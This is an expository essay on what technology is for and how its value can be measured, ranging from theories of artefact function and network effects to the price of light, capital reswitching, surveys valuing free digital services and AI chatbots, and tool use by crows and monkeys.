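A decorator levers open a tin of paint with a screwdriver. On Searle's account, the decorator has given the screwdriver a new function, which makes it hard to explain why driving screws still seems to be its real purpose. Searle could reply that a whole community accepts the usual function, while only the decorator accepts the new one. For Millikan, the screwdriver is only for driving screws, because factories keep making screwdrivers for that purpose. If enough people bought screwdrivers to open paint, and factories made more of them for that reason, opening paint would become a function too. Houkes and Vermaas can say that the decorator has improvised a plan, which becomes a new design only if the decorator teaches it to others. Preston's description seems the most natural: the screwdriver's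 proper function is to drive screws, and at the moment it also has the system function of a lever. This fits the way people complain about tools, since they don't return a screwdriver because it slipped off a paint lid.

Preston's account does less well with failures. Suppose an inventor builds a new kind of tin opener, which jams on the first tin and goes in the bin. On Searle's account, it was for opening tins because the inventor meant it to be. Millikan reaches the same answer by adding what she calls derived functions. An intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, and the opener gets its function from the inventor's intention. Houkes and Vermaas allow a function to rest on a capacity the designer only supposes the object to have, so the opener had a function if the inventor had good reason to expect it to work. But Preston leaves out derived functions, and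 the opener had no ancestors and never opened anything, so she seems to have to say it was never for anything. That is hard to accept because it clearly failed at something.

The third case is a tool whose purpose is unknown. Archaeologists have found more than a hundred hollow, twelve-sided bronze objects in the northern provinces of the Roman Empire, and no surviving Roman text mentions them. On Searle's account, the objects lost their function when the last people who assigned it died, though it is still a fact that those people assigned it. On Millikan's account, they still have their function, because the history of copying has not changed. Houkes and Vermaas would say that someone once had a plan for using them and that people stopped passing it on. Preston can add that they now serve as museum exhibits. On all four accounts, a tool's function depends on people, as a banknote's value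 does, but is not a matter of opinion, so an archaeologist's guess about what the Romans used the objects for can be wrong.

In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton (2020) argues that neither makers' intentions nor current uses can determine what a thing is for, and recommends Millikan's approach. The paint tin example supports Eaton's case against current uses. But the failed opener example suggests that intentions must play some part, and Millikan herself allowed them a role.

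Fertility charms pose a different problem. People have copied them for generations because they believe the charms help women conceive, so that seems to be what the charms are for, although they cannot do it. Millikan's explanation cannot account for this function because it requires past copies to have worked. Charms may still do something else. Heyndels gives the example of a totem pole, which can strengthen a tribe's sense of identity without anyone in the tribe intending or noticing it. If that effect helps explain why the tribe keeps its totem poles, it is a function that depends on people but that nobody assigned, much as a town can have inflation that nobody has noticed.

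### Useful things that are for nothing

These accounts make functions depend on people, but it does not follow that usefulness depends on them in the same way. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker discusses a cosmic ray that strikes a sheet of scrap metal in a swamp and happens to turn it red with white lettering, like a stop sign. She denies that the sheet is a stop sign, because nobody made it to be one. If the ray also melted a second piece of scrap into a sharp-edged wedge, then by Baker's reasoning the wedge would not be an axe, and it would have no function until someone picked it up. A castaway could still use it to chop firewood and keep warm.

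The wedge is useful because of what it can do and what the castaway's body needs. The red sheet could be useful as a sign at a junction, but only because drivers already know what such signs mean and expect one another to obey them.

Preston's point about plates suggests the objection that an axe is useful to a castaway only because other people taught the castaway how to use it. Schmidtz (2022), in *Science, Technology, and Value*, relays a similar remark by Colleen Murphy, that a mobile phone is not much of a tool for someone who lacks the knowledge or the infrastructure to use it. But a castaway can keep the knowledge after everyone who taught it is dead, or work it out by trial and error, as some animals seem to with their own tools. Infrastructure is a different kind of requirement, because one person cannot replace a telephone network by knowing how it works.

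### From the axe to the payment terminal

Technologies differ in how much they need from other people once somebody has made them.

| Technology | What it needs from other people | What a lone castaway could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Axe | Nothing | Chop firewood |
| Battery torch | New batteries | See at night until the batteries run out |
| Telephone | Someone to talk to, with another telephone and a connection | Strip it for wire |
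| Stop sign | Drivers who know the rule and usually follow it | Patch a roof |
| Payment terminal | Banks, accounts and sellers who accept a change in the accounts as payment | Use the screen as a weak lamp |

Someone using a torch depends on other people only for supplies, so a castaway with a solar charger could use one alone. A telephone is useless for conversation to someone who is alone, whatever other equipment they have. But just two castaways on neighbouring islets, with telephones joined by a cable, could warn each other of storms without a phone company, a law or any money.

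A payment terminal would not work for the castaways even if they had electricity and a bank card. In a shop, the terminal reads the card and sends a request to the bank that issued it, which checks the account, approves the payment and later settles with the shop's bank. On the islets, the terminal would still work physically, reading the card's chip and sending a signal, but there would be no account to take money from. The castaways could agree to keep a tally of who owes whom fish and type it into the terminal, but the terminal would then only store the records of an institution they had just invented.

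Many devices belong at several points on this scale. A smartphone works as a torch for anyone who can charge it, as a telephone for people with someone to call, and as a means of payment only where banks and shops accept it.

### How much does another user add?

A telephone becomes more useful as more people get one. Economists call this a network effect. A network of *n* users contains

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

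possible pairs, because each user can call *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Two telephones make one pair, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. Doubling a large network roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair is worth the same, the value of the network therefore grows with the square of the number of users. This is Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, one of the inventors of the Ethernet system for connecting computers.

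Most people call a few friends often and most strangers never, so the pairs are not worth the same. Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly made this objection in 2006 and proposed a slower rate of growth. Suppose that each user's most valuable contact is worth $1 a month, the second 50 cents, the third 33 cents, and so on. In a network of 100 users, each person's contacts are worth

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/99,

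or about $5.18 a month. With 1,000 users the figure is about $7.48. The value of the whole network rises from $518 to about $7,480, or roughly fourteenfold, while the number of pairs rises a hundredfold.

Briscoe and colleagues also pointed out that under Metcalfe's law, two separate networks of equal size would double their combined value by connecting. Operators should then be eager to connect, but they have often refused or demanded payment. This is weaker evidence against the law, because an operator may refuse to keep its customers from leaving. Briscoe and colleagues' own result is not a law of nature either, since it depends on how quickly the value of contacts falls off.

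Both formulas assume that an extra user never does any harm, but one who sends junk messages might. The formulas also leave out people who have not joined.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this point with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that amount or less. A student whose real price was $50 had no reason to ask for $80, because that could mean missing an offer of $60.

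The students also answered the question assuming that the other participants at their university would be asked to leave too, in which case some presumably would. Finally, they stated how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate their accounts.

| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok, average | Instagram, average |
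|---|---|---|
| User leaves, others stay | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| User leaves, and others receive requests to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants leave (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants leave (non-users' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since TikTok is worth less to a user when fewer friends are on it. The change of sign in the third row needs another explanation. A student's well-being, measured in dollars, might be 100 if nobody on campus uses TikTok, 76 if everyone including her uses it, and 21 if everyone except her uses it, because she misses the jokes and the plans. It would then be consistent for her to need $55 to leave alone (76 − 21) and to be willing to pay $24 for everyone to leave (100 − 76).

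Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 40 per cent of those on TikTok and 76 per cent of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it. For comparison, the researchers also asked about Maps, which has no social side, and only 5 per cent of the students said they would prefer a world without it.

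The trap is an equilibrium, like the island's price of five loaves for a pebble. But the islanders are better off for having settled on pebbles, whereas the average student would pay to get out of the trap.

The averages hide a good deal of disagreement. About 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram users. The Instagram average was still negative because users who wanted to be rid of it put larger dollar values on their preference than those who wanted to keep it. When a plain survey question left money out, just 33 per cent of TikTok users said that they would rather live in a world without the platform. Some of those who gave TikTok a negative value may have wanted a month's break from it on campus rather than its end. College students are also heavy users, and older people might answer differently.

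Even so, the experiment reveals a general problem with measuring a product's value by what each person would pay for it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measure of consumers' gains takes other people's use as given. For 1,000 TikTok users with the average answers, that measure would give a benefit of $55,000 over four weeks, yet the same users would together pay $24,000 to be without the platform. The $55 per user correctly measures what access is worth to a student whose friends all have it, but adding up the worth of technologies requires knowing what each is worth compared with nobody having it. For an axe the two values are usually close, because one person's axe rarely makes a neighbour without one feel left out.

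### Do artefacts carry values of their own?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt rejects claims that a technology is itself bad, such as the claim that a platform is bad because it can leave its own users worse off. He endorses the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". As Miller reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people would be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts, and they cannot. Pitt grants that people's values influence what they build, but he regards this as trivial because it is true of every human decision.

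Pitt's main example is a set of road bridges on Long Island. Langdon Winner claimed in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses had built them too low for buses in order to keep Black people, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Other scholars dispute this history, but Pitt's objection does not depend on whether it is true. He argues that a blueprint of a bridge gives its height and the depth of its roadbed, and nothing on the page shows that the height is a human value while the depth is only a measurement.

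Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes defend the opposite view. They hold that an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and its proper use does serve that value because of the design. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A faulty pacemaker fails to promote well-being, so it does not embody that value. A sea dike meets both conditions. Its function is to protect people from floods, which van de Poel and Kroes argue can hardly be separated from the value of safety.

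Heyndels traces the disagreement to what each side takes an artefact to be. If a bridge is only stone and pavement, Pitt is right that nobody will find a value in it, but nobody will find a function in it either. Yet engineers could not work without distinguishing a sound bridge from a defective one. Miller compares values in artefacts to the worth of a five-dollar bill. Pitt's test is too strict, since by the same standard a banknote would have no value.

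Deciding which values an artefact has is harder. Miller describes how early colour film captured light skin well and dark skin badly, and how the standard card for adjusting colours showed a white woman. If the manufacturers never meant to exclude anyone, van de Poel and Kroes cannot say that the film embodied prejudice, only that it failed to embody fairness. Klenk (2021), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that tying values to designers' intentions makes the values hard to discover and leaves no room for them to change. Klenk proposes looking instead at which actions an artefact makes more likely in its circumstances. An armrest across the middle of a bench makes it harder to sleep there, whatever the council intended. But it also helps an old man stand up, so knowing what the bench does is not enough to settle whether it embodies hostility or consideration.

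Miller's best argument is that physical things keep their effects after opinions change. If Winner's story is true, the bridges went on stopping buses long after most Americans had turned against segregation. Letting the buses through would require rebuilding the bridges, whereas a banknote loses its power when people change their minds about it.

None of this gives artefacts a value independent of people. Van de Poel and Kroes themselves describe these values as extrinsic, meaning relative to human standards, and Miller accepts that a gun floating alone in outer space is neutral. A dike could go on protecting villagers who had forgotten who built it and why. If the villagers moved away, it would hold back the sea as well as before but would no longer protect anyone.

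## Can the gains from technology be measured without prices?

An engineer can calculate how high a flood a dike will hold back without knowing the cost of the dike or the price of the houses behind it. If every technology had a physical measure like this, people could compare technologies without prices. Artificial light is the most promising case, because people have wanted the same service from very different devices for thousands of years.

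### From wood fires to light bulbs

In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus lit a wood fire and measured its light with a light meter. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* reports that 9 kilograms of wood burned for three hours, while an eggcupful of sesame oil in a Roman lamp burned all day and gave a better light.

Lumens measure how much visible light a source gives off, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so it takes about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours. A modern bulb takes 54 minutes. For each period, Nordhaus estimated how long a person had to work to get 1,000 lumen-hours, either by gathering wood or earning money for candles or electricity. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* lists his results.

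| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Prehistory (open fire) | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 0.22 hours (13 minutes) |
| 1992 | 0.00012 hours (less than half a second) |

Lighting improved very slowly at first. According to a newspaper article reprinted by the Cato Institute, sixty hours of work in Babylonia around 1750 BC bought as much light as a modern bulb gives in 88 minutes, a rate not much better than a wood fire's. In a radio interview on WFDD, Nordhaus called the history of light "economic history in a nutshell" and said that improvements were modest until about 1800 and enormous afterwards.

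Official price indexes missed most of the fall in the price of light. Statisticians usually compare candles with last year's candles and bulbs with last year's bulbs, so they overlook the gain from switching from candles to bulbs. Suppose a dollar buys 100 lumen-hours from candles or 10,000 from a new electric lamp. If every household switches while neither price changes, an index that tracks candle prices at first and lamp prices later will show no change in the price of light, even though households now pay 99 per cent less for the same amount.

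Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Fouquet (2017), in *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, puts the overstatement Nordhaus found at 25- to 750-fold, depending on the method. Nordhaus inferred that economists may have seriously underestimated real wage growth in general. This is plausible for goods that have changed as much as lamps, but not for services such as haircuts.

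### How much of the measure is physical?

A lamp's efficiency can be measured without prices, in lumens per watt. An open fire gives 0.00235 lumens per watt, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gives about 68. In a passage quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), Nordhaus says that efficiency improved 900-fold between 1800 and 1992. But the work needed to buy the same amount of light fell about 45,000-fold over the same period. The remaining factor of 50 must come from changes outside the lamp, such as cheaper energy and higher wages. If tractors make farm workers more productive and their pay rises, an hour of their work buys more light even if lamps stay the same.

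Counting in hours of work removes the unit of money, because doubling every price and wage would leave the hours unchanged, but the count still depends on wages. Someone who earns $50 an hour works a fifth as long for the same light as someone who earns $10, so anyone who compiles such a series has to choose whose wage to use. For the prehistoric figure, counting all the wood-gathering as work for light overstates the work needed for early light, because a fire also cooks food, warms people and keeps animals away.

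Even the lumen depends on people, because it weights each wavelength by how bright it looks to a typical human eye. An ultraviolet lamp therefore has a rating of almost zero lumens, although bees can see its light.

### When people already have plenty of light

The hours of work measure how much easier light became to get, but not how much more it did for people. Fouquet and Pearson (2015), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimate that the real price of light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total consumption rose 40,000-fold. Population growth explains part of that rise, but light clearly did not become thousands of times as useful to each person. Extra light, like the household's extra buckets of water, goes to less and less important uses. The first lamp in a cottage lets a family sew and read after sunset, while the twentieth might light a cupboard.

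Fouquet tried to allow for this by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they actually pay. In the early nineteenth century, people used very little light and paid a high price for it, so that price shows roughly what the first few units were worth to them. Fouquet adjusted these valuations for later growth in incomes and combined them with newer ones to estimate what people in each year would have paid for each successive amount of light.

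By this measure, the surplus from lighting reached about 12 per cent of Britain's gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of everything a country produces in a year) in the 1870s. It rose more slowly towards 15 per cent until the 1930s, and later fell considerably. Gaslight had made it much easier to work, study and meet people at night, and street lamps had reduced crime. By the 1950s these changes had happened, so cheaper light made less difference. People may still have gained more from light than their grandparents did, because a smaller share of a much larger GDP can be a larger amount.

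Fouquet also found that the first 10 per cent of an average person's travel accounts for 80 per cent of the surplus from transport, and that the ratios for heating and lighting are similar. A count of lumen-hours gives the last tenth of consumption the same weight as the first. To estimate the difference, Fouquet had to use prices and assume that tastes stay the same apart from the effect of rising income.

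### Two ways to make champagne

An electric lamp is better than a candle in nearly every respect, so most people can rank the two without deciding how much each quality matters. Techniques are harder to rank when one needs less work but ties up money for longer. Paul Samuelson gave a famous example in *A Summing Up* (1966), and *A Financial Analysis of Reswitching* sets out its numbers. Technique A for making champagne needs 7 units of labour two periods before the sale. Technique B needs 2 units three periods before the sale and 6 units one period before it.

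Producers pay wages before they have anything to sell, so they must borrow the money or give up the interest it could have earned. If a unit of labour costs $1 and the interest rate per period is *r*, the costs at the time of sale are

A = 7(1 + *r*)²

B = 2(1 + *r*)³ + 6(1 + *r*).

| Interest rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7.00 | $8.00 | A |
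| 25% | $10.94 | $11.41 | A |
| 50% | $15.75 | $15.75 | Neither |
| 75% | $21.44 | $21.22 | B |
| 100% | $28.00 | $28.00 | Neither |
| 150% | $43.75 | $46.25 | A |

Technique A is therefore cheaper below 50 per cent and above 100 per cent, and B is cheaper in between. At low rates, A is cheaper mainly because it needs less labour in total. As the rate rises, B gains because most of its labour comes only one period before the sale. At very high rates, compound interest on B's two early units outweighs that advantage. Switching points of 50 and 100 per cent look unrealistic if a period is a year, but if it is a decade, they are equivalent to about 4.1 and 7.2 per cent a year.

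Ricardo had already found that a change in profits can alter relative prices without any change in labour. Samuelson's example shows that the ranking of two techniques can also reverse, and then reverse back, as the interest rate rises, even though the recipes stay the same. The interest rate depends on social facts, including how much people save and what the central bank does. A hermit making champagne alone could ignore the market rate, but would still have to decide how much worse it is to do the work earlier. Anyone who counts labour alone ranks A first, because it takes 7 units to B's 8, but in effect treats earlier work as no worse than later work.

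### The dispute over capital

The example mattered in a dispute between economists at Cambridge in England, including Joan Robinson and Piero Sraffa, and others at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including Samuelson and Robert Solow. In a common textbook account, the interest rate reflects how scarce capital is, so it falls when a society saves more and capital becomes plentiful. Firms then switch to techniques that use more capital per worker, and output per worker rises.

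Robinson asked what unit economists could use to measure this capital. They can add a loom, a lorry and a barrel of unfinished champagne together only by adding up their prices, and those prices depend on the interest rate. Under technique A, a batch of champagne one period before sale has cost $10.50 if the interest rate is 50 per cent and $14 if it is 100 per cent. The batch is physically the same, but an economist who measured capital in dollars would record a third more capital at the higher rate. Explaining the interest rate by the quantity of capital is therefore circular, because economists need to know the interest rate to calculate that quantity.

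Samuelson's example shows that this is more than a problem of units. If A used more capital than B in a sense that determined which technique firms chose, firms would choose A on one side of a single interest rate and B on the other. Instead they choose A at both low and high rates. In a thesis on the dispute, Allen writes that economists concluded from such cases that a lower interest rate need not lead to techniques that use more capital or to a higher permanent level of consumption. In the champagne example, a workforce that supplies 5,600 units of labour per period can make 800 bottles with A or 700 with B. If interest falls from 120 to 80 per cent, firms switch from A to B and output drops by 100 bottles.

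David Levhari, one of Samuelson's students, argued in 1965 that such a return to an earlier technique could not happen in an economy as a whole. Other economists found counterexamples, and Levhari and Samuelson withdrew the claim the following year. Samuelson later called his earlier belief that output per worker must fall as interest rises "simply wrong", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *reswitching with smooth production* (2012).

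Both sides thus accepted that the reversal is logically possible, and that no single quantity of capital, independent of prices, will rank techniques correctly in every case. They still disagreed about how much the reversal mattered. Robinson's side thought it undermined the textbook explanation of interest and profit. Their opponents replied that such reversals might be rare, and that a more detailed theory can treat each machine as a separate good, so it doesn't need a total quantity of capital. This reply may be enough to defend the theory of prices, but it doesn't provide a way to measure capital without prices.

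### What people would accept to give up a free service

Some of the most widely used technologies, including search engines and maps, are free to use, so their price adds nothing directly to GDP, however much people rely on them. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers tried to value such services by asking people whether they would give one up for a set period in exchange for a set amount of money. Offering different people different amounts shows how many would keep the service at each price.

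In one of the experiments, the researchers paid participants only if they stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month. Many of the other choices were hypothetical. The experiments involved about 80,000 internet users altogether. Geography Realm's *How Much Would You Need to be Paid to Give Up Digital* reports that 2,885 people answered the questions about whole categories of service. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) lists the median amounts people wanted in 2017 to go without each category for a year.

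| Category | Median compensation for a year | The same amount per month |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $1,461 |
| Email | $8,414 | $701 |
| Maps | $3,648 | $304 |
| Video | $1,173 | $98 |
| Online shopping | $842 | $70 |
| Social media | $322 | $27 |
| Music | $168 | $14 |
| Messaging | $155 | $13 |

The researchers suggested that the top three are hard to replace. This makes sense because a person who loses one music service may still have a radio, but few people have another quick way to search the web. The amounts also depend on work and custom. An office worker needs email largely because colleagues and customers send it.

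The figures are rough. At $48 a month, giving up Facebook would be valued at $576 a year, yet the median for giving up all social media for a year was only $322. The groups and methods differed, but any one person should value all social media at least as much as Facebook alone. In BRINK's *How Do You Capture the Economic Value of Free Digital Services*, Collis said the responses contain "a lot of noise", but argued that an imprecise measure of well-being is still better than a precise measure of something else. That is a fair defence of using the method alongside GDP, but not of relying on the exact amounts.

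### Newer estimates for AI chatbots

The same method has produced several estimates for generative AI. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimate Americans' consumer surplus at about $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for four leading providers. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, offering each person a single amount between $1 and $500 to go without all AI chatbots for a month.

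The average value rose from $98 to $124.50 a month, and the number of adult users from about 99 million to 115 million. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by twelve months gives a yearly surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Nguyen puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026 in *What is generative AI worth?* The value per user had fallen slightly since March, but there were more users. New users may have lowered the average without anyone valuing the tools less.

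The median in March 2026 was $11.48 a month, so a minority who would demand large sums account for most of the total. If every user had the median value, the yearly figure would be about $16 billion. The average also depends on the highest offer, which was $500. About 12 per cent of the participants refused it, and the calculation counts them as if they would have accepted it. If they had all wanted $1,000, the average would have been $60 higher.

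Nobody in these surveys lost access, and almost half of the users had chatbots for work. Some of them may have wanted compensation mainly because their colleagues or competitors would keep using the tools. As in the study of students on TikTok, adding up what each person would demand can then overstate the technology's value to everyone together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure omits harms and benefits to others.

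The method avoids the market price of a service but still measures its value in money, so the result depends on how much money people have. The $17,530 for search engines is half a year's pay to someone who earns $35,000, while a rich person might ask for more even though the money would matter less to them. Adding up the answers counts every dollar equally, no matter who receives it.

### What people can do

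In 1979, the economist Amartya Sen proposed judging progress by what people are able to do and be, rather than by their goods or satisfaction. He calls what a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in local life, "functionings", and the real opportunities to achieve them "capabilities". Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

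A bicycle lets most people travel several miles in an hour, but not if they cannot use their legs or have no safe road. A lamp lets people read at night only if they can read. Measuring what people can do with a technology can therefore reveal differences between them that a count of bicycles or lumen-hours would not. It also corrects a weakness in asking people what they would accept to give something up. People who have lived with very little may have learned to expect little, so a woman who was never allowed to go to school might ask for almost nothing to give up a library.

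Capabilities can be measured without prices, but many of them depend on social facts. Sen liked Adam Smith's observation that an English labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same in each society, but what a person needs for it depends on custom.

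Someone also has to decide which capabilities matter and how much. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, gives each country a score between 0 and 1 for health, education and income. Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, and another scores 0.69 on all three. Averaging the scores gives 0.70 and 0.69, so the first country is ahead. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.68 and 0.69, so the second is ahead. The UN changed from the first method to the second in 2010 because the second penalises uneven development. No fact about either country can settle which method is right. The index also still depends on prices, because it includes income.

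### Years of life

Of these measures, years of life depend least on social conventions. If water filters save five children a year in a district, and each child would otherwise have lost sixty years, the filters add 300 years of life for every year of use. The calculation uses no prices, wages or opinions. It needs an estimate of what would have happened without the filters, which is difficult to make when vaccines, better food and clean water arrive together.

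This measure misses improvements that don't prolong life. An artificial hip may add no years, but it lets someone climb stairs without pain. Health economists try to count such benefits in quality-adjusted life years. In one method, they ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a particular condition. If the answer for a bad hip is seven, each year with it counts as 0.7. An operation that raises this to 0.9 for fifteen years gains 15 × 0.2 = 3 quality-adjusted years. The weights come from people's judgements, and many people reject the implication that prolonging the life of someone with a permanent disability counts for less than prolonging someone else's by the same amount.

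Added years of life can be counted without prices, but Nordhaus later had to put a dollar value on them to compare them with other kinds of progress, such as lamps and cars. Economists often derive such a value from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year to face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. Using values of this kind, Nordhaus estimated that the longer lives Americans gained in the twentieth century were worth about as much as all the growth in their consumption of other things.

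### What each measure avoids

| Measure | Social facts it avoids | Judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lumens per watt | Prices, wages and expectations | That brightness to a human eye is what counts |
| Hours of work for a given amount of light | The unit of money and its inflation | Whose wage to use, and how much of a fire's cost belongs to light |
| Labour needed per bottle | The interest rate | That it does not matter when people do the work |
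| Payment to give up a free service | The service's market price | How to compare a dollar to a rich person with a dollar to a poor one |
| Capabilities | Prices, and what people have learned to expect | Which abilities matter, and how much |
| Years of life | Prices, wages and customs | How to count illness, disability and age |

Some comparisons need very little of this judgement. If a third way of making champagne took 6 units of labour two periods before sale, it would be cheaper than technique A at every interest rate, because it would need less labour at the same point before sale. A filter that removes viruses as well as everything an older one removes is at least as good for anyone who wants clean water, provided it takes no more effort and has no new faults. But if the new filter takes an hour to clean a litre and the old one takes a minute, the better choice for a hiker depends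 on how thirsty they are and how likely the water is to contain viruses.

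## Can value be defined for creatures without human institutions?

Much like a thirsty hiker choosing between filters, a hungry crow can face a choice between a tool that takes more effort to get and one that works more slowly. Crows on the Pacific island of New Caledonia use sticks to pull grubs and spiders out of holes. Some pick up a plain twig or leaf stalk from the forest floor, while others make a hook. The University of St Andrews' *Crows ‘hooked’ on fast food* (2018) describes how a crow finds the right kind of plant, cuts off a forked twig, holds it underfoot, and carves, nibbles and peels the tip into shape.

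### The crow's hook

In *Hook innovation boosts foraging efficiency in tool-using crows* (2018), the biologists James St Clair, Christian Rutz and colleagues report that wild-caught crows got food two to ten times faster with hooked tools than with plain ones, depending on the task. The hooked tools were faster whatever the tool's material, the prey or the setting.

Suppose a crow needs 60 seconds to extract a grub with a plain stick and 15 with a hook. The hook saves 45 seconds per grub, so if it takes three minutes to make and plain sticks are lying around, the crow recovers that time after four grubs. A crow that drops its hook after two grubs has spent more time making it than it saved, so it should look after a hook more carefully than a plain stick.

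Klump, St Clair and colleagues tested this prediction in *New Caledonian crows keep 'valuable' hooked tools safer than basic non-hooked tools* (2021). They first offered crows one hooked tool among twenty plain ones, and most crows used the hooked one to get food. They then found that, while eating, crows trapped hooked tools they had made underfoot or pushed them into holes in 95 per cent of 172 cases, compared with 87 per cent of 85 cases for plain sticks they had picked from leaf litter.

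These tools also differed in material and in the work that went into them, so Klump and colleagues gave eight of the birds ready-made tools cut from the same plant. The gap shrank to 95 against 91 per cent, which could easily be chance, although the birds still stored the hooked tools in holes more often. The crows took no better care of hooks they had made themselves than of hooks the researchers gave them, though with so few birds the study could have missed a small difference. Klump and colleagues point out that a lost hook takes the same effort to replace whoever made it, so a crow that valued its own work more would be making a mistake. Menger similarly argued that the labour spent obtaining a diamond has no bearing on its value.

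Scarcity probably matters to crows as well. In *Context-dependent 'safekeeping' of foraging tools in New Caledonian crows*, Klump, van der Wal and colleagues (2015) studied how the consequences of losing a tool affect the care crows take of it, and found that crows secured their tools more often when feeding high above the ground. If spare tools were always within reach, a crow would have little reason to guard the one it had.

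The time a crow takes to catch a grub with a tool is more direct evidence of the tool's value to it than how carefully it stores the tool, because catching time measures what the tool does for the crow, whether or not the crow appreciates it. This makes the crow's hook the strongest case of a technology whose value does not depend on human constructs. A castaway may have learned to use an axe from other people, but no human taught the crow to make a hook, and no other crow has to recognise the hook or accept it in exchange. Biologists do not know whether young crows inherit the skill or learn it by watching others, but either way a crow can keep using it alone, as a castaway can.

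However, a hook's use value depends on what the crow is trying to catch and on its need to eat, so the hook is not valuable in itself. Crows use only plain sticks to pull beetle larvae out of rotting candlenut logs, where these work better than hooks.

### Monkeys with a budget

Adam Smith remarked that nobody had ever seen two dogs make a fair and deliberate exchange of bones. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to trade with humans. In each session a monkey had a tray of identical aluminium discs. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of its chamber, each showing a dish of food and holding out an empty hand. The monkey gave a disc to one of them and received the food from that person's dish.

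The researchers first gave each of three monkeys twelve discs to divide between apple and another food it liked, at one piece per disc. They then halved the price of apple by giving two pieces per disc. Cheaper apple also makes a monkey richer, so they took away some of the discs to separate the two effects. A monkey called FL, for example, had been buying about 5.6 pieces of apple and 6.4 of gelatin. At the new prices the same food would have cost

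5.6 ÷ 2 + 6.4 = 9.2 discs,

so the researchers gave it ten.

| Monkey | Discs, before and after | Share spent on apple | Pieces of apple per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL | 12, then 10 | 47%, then 69% | 5.6, then 13.8 |
| NN | 12, then 10 | 42%, then 64% | 5.0, then 12.8 |
| AG | 12, then 9 | 51%, then 50% | 6.1, then 9.0 |

FL and NN shifted their spending towards the cheaper food, as economists would expect of human shoppers. AG got more apple only because each disc now bought two pieces. It may have preferred to spend half its discs on apple at either price, or it may have ignored prices. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that always reached left would also have spent half its discs on each food.

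In a later experiment, two experimenters each gave one or two pieces of apple with equal probability. The first showed one piece and sometimes added another, while the second showed two and sometimes took one away. Five monkeys traded with the first experimenter 71 per cent of the time, although both gave the same amount on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's special dislike of losses may therefore be innate and older than markets. If so, how much an animal values food can depend on what it has just been led to expect, even without a culture of buying and selling.

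Chen and colleagues call the discs a fiat currency, but responding to prices does not show that an animal has money. In experiments that they review, rats and pigeons with a limited number of lever presses also adjusted their choices when the price of a food changed, even though a lever press is not money. The discs are more like money because a monkey can hold one and choose where to spend it. Yet the discs went only from monkey to human, and the humans decided how many to issue and what each would buy. Like a fairground token, a disc could be spent only with its issuer, so without the experimenters it would have bought nothing, however much the monkeys wanted apple.

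### Sunglasses for an egg

The macaques around the Uluwatu temple in Bali began trading without training by researchers. They steal hats, shoes, glasses and phones from visitors, and temple staff offer them food to get the objects back, typically a raw egg, a small bag of fruit or a cracker. Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed these thefts and trades on 273 days for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021).

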